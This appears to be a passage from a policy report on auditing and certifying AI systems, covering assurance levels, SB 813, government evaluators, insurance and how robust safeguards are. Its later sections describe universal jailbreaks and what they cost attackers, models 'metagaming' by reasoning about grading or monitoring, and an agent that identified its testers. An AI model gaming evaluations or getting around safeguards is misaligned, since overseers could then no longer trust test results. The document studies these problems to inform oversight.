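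To supervise auditors, the paper proposes a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards subject to government approval, inspect audits and revoke credentials. Auditors would still need criteria to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough.

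### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much of an audit's conclusion depends on trust. A high level does not mean a system is safe, since an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs and dates below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible |
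|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through its interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the system's internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
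| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring and hardware are sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records, several separate teams and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 with heavy investment |

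Suppose a developer secretly sells one client a version of its model without the usual filters. An AAL-1 auditor would not find out. An AAL-2 auditor would notice only if the version turned up in the sampled records. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the developer's computing records with the systems it has disclosed, and would probably discover the discrepancy. An AAL-4 auditor should find even a small system the developer was working hard to hide.

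Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They admit that some other industries would not count AAL-1 as an audit. AAL-1 auditors might typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A buyer would learn little from this about what an attacker could do with the system in three months.

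The paper that proposes the AAL scale describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. One reason is that small actions can have large consequences. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can disable a safeguard with a simple change. An auditor would have to rule out such actions continuously, without collecting so much sensitive information that the audit became a security risk.

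Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, may help, but they are still too slow to use at scale. Researchers have also tested a system in which neither the evaluator nor the developer sees the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

A simpler way to monitor a company continuously is to embed auditors in it, as Anthropic has done with METR. But an AAL-3 auditor would need full access to the models, including the architecture that METR generally cannot see.

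### Regulatory markets

In an older proposal, *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) want governments to license private bodies to regulate companies, not only audit them, and to require companies to buy these services. They first applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield had developed the general model in a 2017 book. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

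The government would set a target, such as a low rate of accidents involving self-driving cars, and several licensed regulators would compete to achieve it. One might require carmakers to share driving data and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour, while another might invent a cheaper method. The regulators could write rules and collect fines. Each carmaker would have to sign up with one of them but could switch to another.

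Hadfield and Clark think accredited private certifiers would solve two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures cannot write sufficiently technical rules for AI. Governments have therefore turned to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. This creates the second problem, a democratic deficit, when the standards involve political choices. People disagree about what counts as fair treatment by a hiring program, whereas everyone agrees that a steamboat's boiler should not explode. The public must also pay to read most of these standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 ISO standards for AI, under a licence that forbids sharing them.

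Robustness also involves a political choice, because a stricter filter refuses more legitimate users. One Chinese standard sets this balance by requiring generative AI services to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions they should refuse, and at most 5% of questions they should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect on the quality and cost of these services is unknown. The thresholds also apply to test results, whereas regulatory markets depend on real-world outcomes.

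That dependence is the proposal's weak point for safeguards. Companies will look for an undemanding regulator if they can switch freely. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government set would lose its licence. The reply works if the government can measure those outcomes. It can count car crashes, but it would struggle to count leaked addresses, since many victims never learn where a thief got theirs. If the outcome is the absence of a catastrophe, a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for years.

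### What California cut from SB 813

The idea has had some influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of its main inspirations, and proposes competing private bodies that would hold developers to an elevated standard of care. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, began with a similar division of labour. Its sponsor was Fathom, which also employs Bri Treece, one of Brundage's co-authors. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, Omidyar Network, which supported the bill, told legislators that the state would set "desired public-interest outcomes" and accredited experts would verify them.

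Hadfield and Clark would require companies to use a private regulator, whereas SB 813 offered them a reward for doing so. Under the March 2025 draft, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the reward as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified system. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield", a defence that developers could raise against certain claims. The certifiers would have had to be financially independent and would have served three-year terms, according to Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. McNerney's office said that developers that failed to meet the standards would have risked losing their certificates.

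The reward soon shrank, and by May 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the bill offered only a presumption in court that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The Senate's floor analysis of January 2026 lists no protection from liability among the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate still mentions the presumption. The January draft renamed the certifiers IVOs and had a new state commission designate them, but they could still certify systems and withdraw certificates. Fathom promised "enforceable, certifiable standards". The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, but the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*.

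By July, the draft no longer included the power to certify and instead had IVOs apply the commission's advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly committee suggested adding working groups of outside experts. Legislators kept the working groups in the final law but dropped the commission and its standards.

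The enacted law therefore lacks both features that regulatory markets depend on. The state sets no outcomes for AI systems, and no company has to hire an IVO. The liability shield might have led companies to hire one voluntarily, but Brundage and colleagues warn against giving them "something for nothing", meaning broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. Without a shield, a developer's main legal reason to hire an IVO is that a court may consider the audit as evidence.

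A federal proposal is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the Act.

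### Company audits and product marks

Supporters of private certification disagree about what to certify. Brundage and colleagues want certifiers to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A developer might submit its safest model while running riskier ones elsewhere, or loosen a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when an agent carries out a series of tasks that each look harmless. A company might also protect its public service well but its stored models badly, so that a thief could copy a model and run it without safeguards.

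Most buyers have narrower questions, which a report on the developer's safety culture would not answer. A shop wants to know whether to put an assistant on its website, and its customers want to know whether the assistant will give away their addresses. Yet Brundage and colleagues need these buyers, since they expect audits to spread partly because customers and insurers will favour audited products. They cite Underwriters Laboratories as proof that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it. A shopper can rely on its mark on a toaster without knowing anything about the manufacturer's management.

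The assurance levels make this conflict worse. AAL-1 covers a single system, which suits a buyer, but it provides the weakest assurance. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company as well as examining it more thoroughly, so no level of the plan offers a thorough examination of just one system. The plan also excludes companies that only deploy other companies' models, including the shop.

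The two aims can be reconciled if each certificate covers only what was examined. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a company from one of its products. A certificate could avoid this by stating only that this assistant, with this model and filter, withstood a month of attempts to steal addresses. Brundage and colleagues already want every certification to specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment on which it depends. An audit of the developer could support the shop's certificate by confirming, for instance, that the model the shop receives is the one the auditor examined.

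Someone would have to pay for both assessments. A frontier developer can spread the cost of an audit over millions of users, but few online shops could afford even the $300,000 that an AAL-1 audit might cost. A cheaper product test would probably cover fewer attacks, but the shop's customers would see the same badge as they would after a more thorough test.

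## The case against private certificates, and the alternatives

Opponents of private certificates disagree about what should replace them. Trade associations want legislators to wait until auditors have standards. Some civil-society groups want public bodies to have more power over AI testing, and lawyers who represent injured people would rather rely on the courts.

### Auditors without standards

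The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, the bill that created the auditors' register, at a state Senate hearing in July 2025. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, reports that the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". A register could do this if it listed a careful auditor next to a careless one. An online shop could not tell them apart and might well hire the cheaper. If the shop's AI assistant then leaked addresses, other shops would think less of both auditors.

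The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, made a fuller case against SB 813 in an August 2026 letter. It objected that California would approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what the audit should examine. It also argued that early approval could entrench particular benchmarks before anyone knew whether they were good.

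BSA's best argument is that designation by California lends an auditor the state's credibility. Customers and courts will tend to believe a designated auditor, yet the bill did not require applicants to have experience auditing AI, hold accreditation or show that anyone independent had validated their methods. SB 813 makes the state disclaim any endorsement of AI systems, but designation still amounts to endorsing the auditor.

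BSA's members are among the companies that auditors would examine, and it prefers impact assessments, in which a company studies the likely effects of its own system. The letter also welcomed the removal of the commission that would have written California's standards. BSA wants international bodies to write the standards instead, and notes that the ISO/IEC committee on AI has already published more than 20. This position is consistent, but it would let companies put off audits until those bodies agree on a robustness standard.

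Supporters of certifiers reply that auditors and standards develop together. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee pointed out in 2025 that firms such as Holistic AI and Babl already audit AI systems, largely because New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring tools. The advocacy group TechEquity Action, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405, argued that the register would help create standard practices and a profession to follow them. New York's experience shows that a legal duty can produce auditors, but not whether those auditors are good.

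Evaluators may be unable to enforce even the standards they agree on. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for their working conditions, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biology specialist, agreed with OpenAI on five days to test the Astra model before release and received four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed what had happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

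### False comfort

Some researchers object, more fundamentally, that even a careful certifier with a good written standard could mislead people. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in its first year or so that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant a confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still recommends outside testing, because testers find weaknesses that developers can fix.

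Researchers were still making similar points in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to show that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a complete system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of error. A certificate for the shop's whole assistant would therefore be less reliable than one for the model alone.

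An unreliable certificate can do more harm than none. A shop without a certificate might let its AI assistant look up only the logged-in customer's order, so that a thief who gets past the assistant's safety filter finds one address. If the shop then receives a certificate, it might decide that the filter is enough and connect the assistant to the whole database. The certificate would have made a serious leak more likely, even if the certifier found and reported some real faults.

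Accrediting the certifiers may not solve this. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who work on or study AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should accredit them. Some also complained that standards narrow what they look at. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common these views are, but they show that people in the field disagree about what makes an auditor competent.

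Supporters can answer that buyers will use these systems anyway, and that a buyer without a certificate will rely on the developer's marketing, which is worse evidence than almost any test. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluation results among the best evidence on safety. Mallen himself thinks some findings are strong, including evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue distant goals. A narrowly worded certificate would also give less false comfort than a badge labeled "safe".

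An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Several certifiers would test the same hundred deployed systems without seeing one another's results, and researchers would count each system's failures over the following year. If the certifiers disagreed widely, or the systems that passed failed as often as the rest, the Chamber and BSA would be right that designation is premature. If the certifiers agreed and their results predicted failures, delaying designation would leave people using systems that a certifier could have flagged. The researchers would also need to check whether businesses with certificates drop other precautions.

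### The cost of entry

Compulsory certification may also protect large companies from competition. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, records several versions of this objection. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat" around established companies. The developer Generally Intelligent thought it too early for licensing and expected other policies to achieve the same goals with less harm to newcomers. OpenAI, an established company, told NTIA that it supported licences for the most capable future models.

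An AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 10% to 20% for a start-up that earns $3 million.

Delay is another drawback. The International Center for Law & Economics told NTIA that a licensing requirement could slow even the correction of errors in products already in use. This matters a great deal for robustness. If someone publishes a way past the shop's filter, the shop should change the filter the same day, without waiting for a certifier to approve the new one. A compulsory scheme would therefore have to let companies make urgent repairs first and have them checked later.

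The usual reply to concerns about the burden on newcomers is to exempt small companies, as Illinois does. But when Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. An exemption helps newcomers only by leaving their systems unchecked, so easing their burden conflicts with guarding against dangerous small models.

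NTIA judged it impractical to require certification of every AI system, but thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness. A little-known start-up may gain more from certification than Microsoft would. BSA doubts a voluntary scheme would stay voluntary. SB 813 makes an audit relevant in court, so companies may feel obliged to buy one in case a customer sues. BSA asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence.

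Whether certification keeps newcomers out depends on how much of the cost is fixed and how many customers a certificate brings in, both of which can be measured. If a certifier can test a small company's single product for $10,000, and large buyers then agree to consider the product, certification could help start-ups. If every applicant must pay for an audit nearly as extensive as a frontier developer's, most start-ups will not apply.

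### Government evaluators

The US government does much of the testing of cars itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests them, publishes the results and sets national standards. The carmaker does not choose the tester. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that letting AI companies police their own models, without a clear role for government, weakens independent checks. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to an earlier version of SB 813, which gave private bodies the power to certify, as a privatisation of regulatory authority.

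A public evaluator can also use secret intelligence. A government team may know which weapons a terrorist group is trying to build, while a private certifier has to guess.

The British institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Developers give it access voluntarily, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among those that have worked with it. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, some before release.

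The institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. It begins with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks trying to draw more out of the model and inventing new attacks. In the most serious cases, experts mount a full attack on the safeguards, and researchers may run trials in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. This tier can take several weeks.

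The institute gives away its testing software but publishes only selected findings. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. On its first anniversary, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a model. It is not a regulator, so the developer decides whether to release the model.

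The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* that this voluntary approach did not provide proper assurance. It called for new legal powers, and for tests designed with each sector's regulators to fit the setting where people would use the system. The government said in 2024 that it planned to give its AI Safety Institute a legal basis.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the rules for these reviews in September. Neither the government nor the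 developer has to publish the results or reveal that a review took place, though OpenAI chose to reveal that it had submitted Astra.

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Its director lost the job in April within days of taking it, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said anonymously that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring more money.

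CAISSI, too, relies on outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI. The questions are near the line between legitimate research and weapons work, and Scale keeps them private. A government that relies on such partners still has to judge how far it can trust them.

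The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough to show whether the provider complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The provider must give access, which can include source code. The Commission can call on the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses.

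These powers let the Commission investigate and punish, but the Act does not require it to test every model before release, and there is no certificate for models it has examined and found sound. So even in the EU, a shop cannot find out from the government whether its assistant is robust.

Those who favour private certifiers can reply that the two institutes with the most experience of testing rarely tell buyers what they need to know, and that the American one shows how quickly politics can disrupt a public evaluator. Public budgets would also limit the number of audits. If CAISSI spent its entire budget on audits at the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues propose, it could afford between 16 and 33 a year. The British institute could afford roughly 130 to 270. Either budget would cover the handful of frontier developers, but few of the companies that build products on their models.

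The case for public testing is therefore strongest for frontier models and weakest for deployed products such as the shop's assistant. The dispute over frontier models is mainly about whether a public evaluator can keep its experts and publish a damaging finding about an important national company when ministers would rather it did not. CAISI's recent record is discouraging. The British record is hard to judge because outsiders do not know what the institute has chosen to leave out.

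### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, with or without a certificate. The Consumer Attorneys of California relied on this principle when they opposed the liability shield in the first version of SB 813. They argued that courts already decide whether a company acted reasonably and can take a good certifier's standards into account. If the standards turn out to be poor, the victim should still be able to sue.

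In its 2025 analysis of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee described a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the draft, the pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The committee added that companies would have had a reason not to investigate a certified system, since knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional.

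This is a strong argument against immunity, but the enacted law doesn't grant any. Whether liability would make certificates unnecessary depends partly on insurers. Few shops can test a filter, but an insurer that pays for leaks can hire people who know how.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 shops and a leak costs it $200,000. Eighty of the shops have sound filters and a 1% chance of a leak each year. The other 20 have weak filters and a 21% chance. The insurer should expect five leaks a year, costing $1 million. If it tests every shop for $2,000 each and refuses cover until the weak ones repair their filters, it should expect only one leak. The tests cost $200,000 and reduce expected claims by $800,000.

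The insurer also has a reason to test well. Each weak filter it wrongly passes costs it an average of $42,000 a year, while a certifier that makes the same mistake keeps its fee and may never hear about the leak. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival that tests better can offer the sound shops lower premiums and leave the first insurer with the weak ones.

This reasoning works for losses that are frequent and moderate in size. Suppose instead a frontier model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be worth buying. But if the policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to insist on the safeguard. The developer has no financial reason to buy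 it either if it would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, because its own expected loss is then at most $5 million a year.

The rarity of claims weakens the incentive further. An insurer that never tests the model has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. It can charge less than a careful rival, and no one can tell from its accounts that it has been careless. It also has no past claims from which to learn which safeguards work.

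Many small losses can become one large loss if they share a cause. The 100 shops may all use the same model, and a single new attack could defeat all their filters in the same week. The insurer would then owe $20 million, rather than the $1 million it expected to pay in a year. It may respond by excluding such attacks from the policy, and would then have no reason to test for them.

Supporters of certifiers add that courts act only after someone is harmed, and that the victim first has to find out who caused the harm, which is rarely easy when an address has leaked. They also argue that liability works better with audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of AB 1405 that audits leave a record of whether a company took reasonable care, which a court would otherwise have to reconstruct from the company's own files. An insurer can use the same record to set premiums, and the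 company behind AIUC-1 already sells insurance alongside its certificates.

Certifiers, like insurers, struggle with very rare disasters, and neither could pay for a $50 billion loss. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how AI losses turn out to be distributed. If most of the damage comes from frequent leaks that victims can trace, insurers will soon have enough claims to tell good filters from bad ones. If most of it comes from one disaster every few decades, insurers will collect premiums for years and learn almost nothing about which safeguards would prevent it.

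## Whether tests can support a certificate, and for how long

Insurers learn about safeguards from claims, which come only after failures. A certifier can look for failures before they harm anyone, but rare failures are hard to find in tests too, so finding none is weaker evidence of safety than a buyer might think.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a certifier sends the online shop's assistant 3,000 requests for other customers' addresses, and the assistant refuses every one. The certifier still cannot conclude that the assistant never leaks an address. If the assistant leaks with probability p on each request, independently of the others, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier can rule out any leak rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is almost exactly 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05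 is about −3.

After 3,000 requests without a leak, 3/n is 0.1%, so the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the assistant leaks on at most one request in a thousand. That rate would still allow 1,000 leaks in a million requests. To support a claim of at most one leak in a million, the certifier would need three million refusals without a leak. A test that finds failures also has a margin of error. A model that refused 380 of 400 harmful requests could have a true failure rate between about 3% and 8%.

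Three million automated requests may well be affordable, but the calculation also requires them to be a random sample of what people will actually send, which is harder to achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that comes fairly close. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model, replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, and had software label the results. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a certifier who checked 3,000 ordinary answers would have a 77% chance of finding no such violations.

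OpenAI also tested the method by using it to predict the previous model's behaviour and comparing the prediction with what that model had done. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for the rarest kinds of violation. This is good evidence about ordinary use, although the sample leaves out images and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A certifier would need access to the developer's records to repeat the test, and most of the conversations would come from people who were not trying to attack the model.

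### Why attackers break the calculation

A thief who wants an address will keep sending requests, and this persistence helps even a thief with no skill. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one leak. A skilled thief does better by using each refusal to decide what to try next.

An attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, can reuse it. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. If one user in 100,000 has a universal jailbreak that always works, and everyone sends the same number of requests, the average failure rate is only 0.001%. A certifier could truthfully report that figure even though the people most likely to do harm got everything they asked for.

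OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched on, the attacker succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that rate fell to 0%.

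The 0% applies to that one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also attacked the system in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the particular jailbreaks that AISI had reported before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. A certifier who had rerun only OpenAI's best attack would have reported a perfect score for a system that experts could still break.

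### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would cover attacks that nobody has tried. The best-known way to obtain one for large neural networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. Take a program that classifies photographs. The smoothed version makes thousands of copies of each photograph, adds different random noise to every copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins with a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, an attacker cannot change it by altering the photograph by less than

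R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. To find the size of an alteration, square the change to each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. The guarantee holds because a small alteration barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the attacker cannot move enough copies across the line to change the majority.

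With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. The attacker could change all of them by 0.003 each, which is less than one step on a screen's usual scale of 256 brightness levels, or change a single value completely, without altering the answer. Because the certifier has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level, such as 99.9%. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified as stable.

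Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing words. This can guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same if an attacker changes up to a certain number of words. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not send her address" reverses the instruction. "Where does she live?" and "Which door should the courier knock on?" have no words in common, yet a thief could use either to find her home. A guarantee about small edits to the first question therefore does not cover the second.

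A certifier can avoid some of this trouble by limiting the conditions to which a claim applies. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues borrow the car industry's idea of an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as the range of light levels and the amount of electronic noise in a camera. Within that domain, the certifier adds noise of increasing strength and checks how far performance falls. This suits their example, a program that classifies images of skin lesions, but they concede that little is known about how well such methods work outside the laboratory. Nobody can list the full domain of the shop's assistant, because it includes anything a customer can type.

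### Rating the attacker's effort

Certifiers of smart cards and firewalls have long had to deal with skilled attackers. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products whose certificates many governments recognise, an evaluator tries to break the product and scores the effort a successful attack takes by adding up five factors. The certifiers do not promise a proof of security or a failure rate.

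| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for several experts in different fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for the most closely guarded design details |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several kinds of custom-built tools |

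The easiest attack that works determines the result. If it scores below 10, the product fails at every level. If it scores 25 or more, the product counts as resistant even to attackers with high potential, with three grades in between. A buyer can see from the grade what kind of attacker the product should withstand. The shop might accept an assistant that a team of specialists could break in six months, but not one that an amateur could break in a day.

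A score for the effort an attack takes can go out of date even if the product does not change, because an attack that once took an expert months may later be available as a free program. Smart card evaluators partly allow for this by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. AI certifiers would need to do the same, since a universal jailbreak that takes an expert hours to find can take a novice seconds to reuse.

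### How long deployed safeguards hold

AISI already measures safeguards by the effort needed to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they attacked, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a comparable model with no safeguards.

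The effort needed to break safeguards varied widely, however. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the newer one took over seven hours and a new attack. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, reported similar gaps in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about five hours to break for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers took anywhere from half an hour to five hours.

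A certificate that reported only the biological result would therefore lead the shop to greatly overestimate the robustness of the model it had bought. Developers have put most of their effort into biological safeguards, and AISI thinks such effort explains most of the differences in robustness between systems. Greater intelligence does not seem to make a model much more robust. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

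Davies calls time to break a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. It also fits awkwardly into the Common Criteria table, whose smallest unit of time is a day. The seven-hour attack would score 0 for time and 6 for an expert's skill. If the expert needed only public information, an ordinary account and an ordinary computer, the total would be 6, and the system would fail. The ten-minute attack could score no more than 6 either, so the table would not show the fortyfold improvement. That improvement is still worth having, since seven hours of expert work would put off many amateurs, and a standard for AI would need finer steps below a day.

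For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. It calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

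An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, often within hours. This does not contradict FAR.AI's result, because the attackers were so different. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. AISI's experts could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and, in real time, how the filters classified each attempt. An ordinary attacker would have none of this information and would probably need more effort than AISI did. On the Common Criteria scale, inside knowledge of this kind could add 7 points if the attack required it, bringing the total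 to 13, which is enough for the lowest passing grade.

FAR.AI warns that its result is "not a certificate of safety", and a certifier's endorsement would not make it one. A certifier could, however, state that nobody found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol with a named toolkit and a budget of $14,000. That claim would be narrow, but another laboratory could check it, and a buyer could use it to rule out models that can be broken for far less money.

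### When the test is at fault

A test may not measure what the certifier thinks it does, though the discussion so far has assumed that it does. One reason is that testers often examine a different system from the one the public uses. To learn what a model can do, AISI tests it with the developer's filters switched off and may give it access to the open internet. OpenAI likewise runs some of its jailbreak tests on the model without its full safeguards. Both have good reasons, but a certifier who copied the results into the shop's certificate would be describing a different assistant from the one customers can use.

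The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than its predecessor on a set of alignment tests, and especially often when OpenAI gave it impossible programming tasks. OpenAI thinks testers can treat such results like those from an exam whose questions the model saw during training.

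OpenAI found almost no metagaming when it replayed real conversations, which suggests that realistic tests are much less vulnerable. However, its measurements cover only suspicions that the model writes down in its reasoning. A certifier would also find it hard to make every test realistic. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent it had confined to a test environment identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was.

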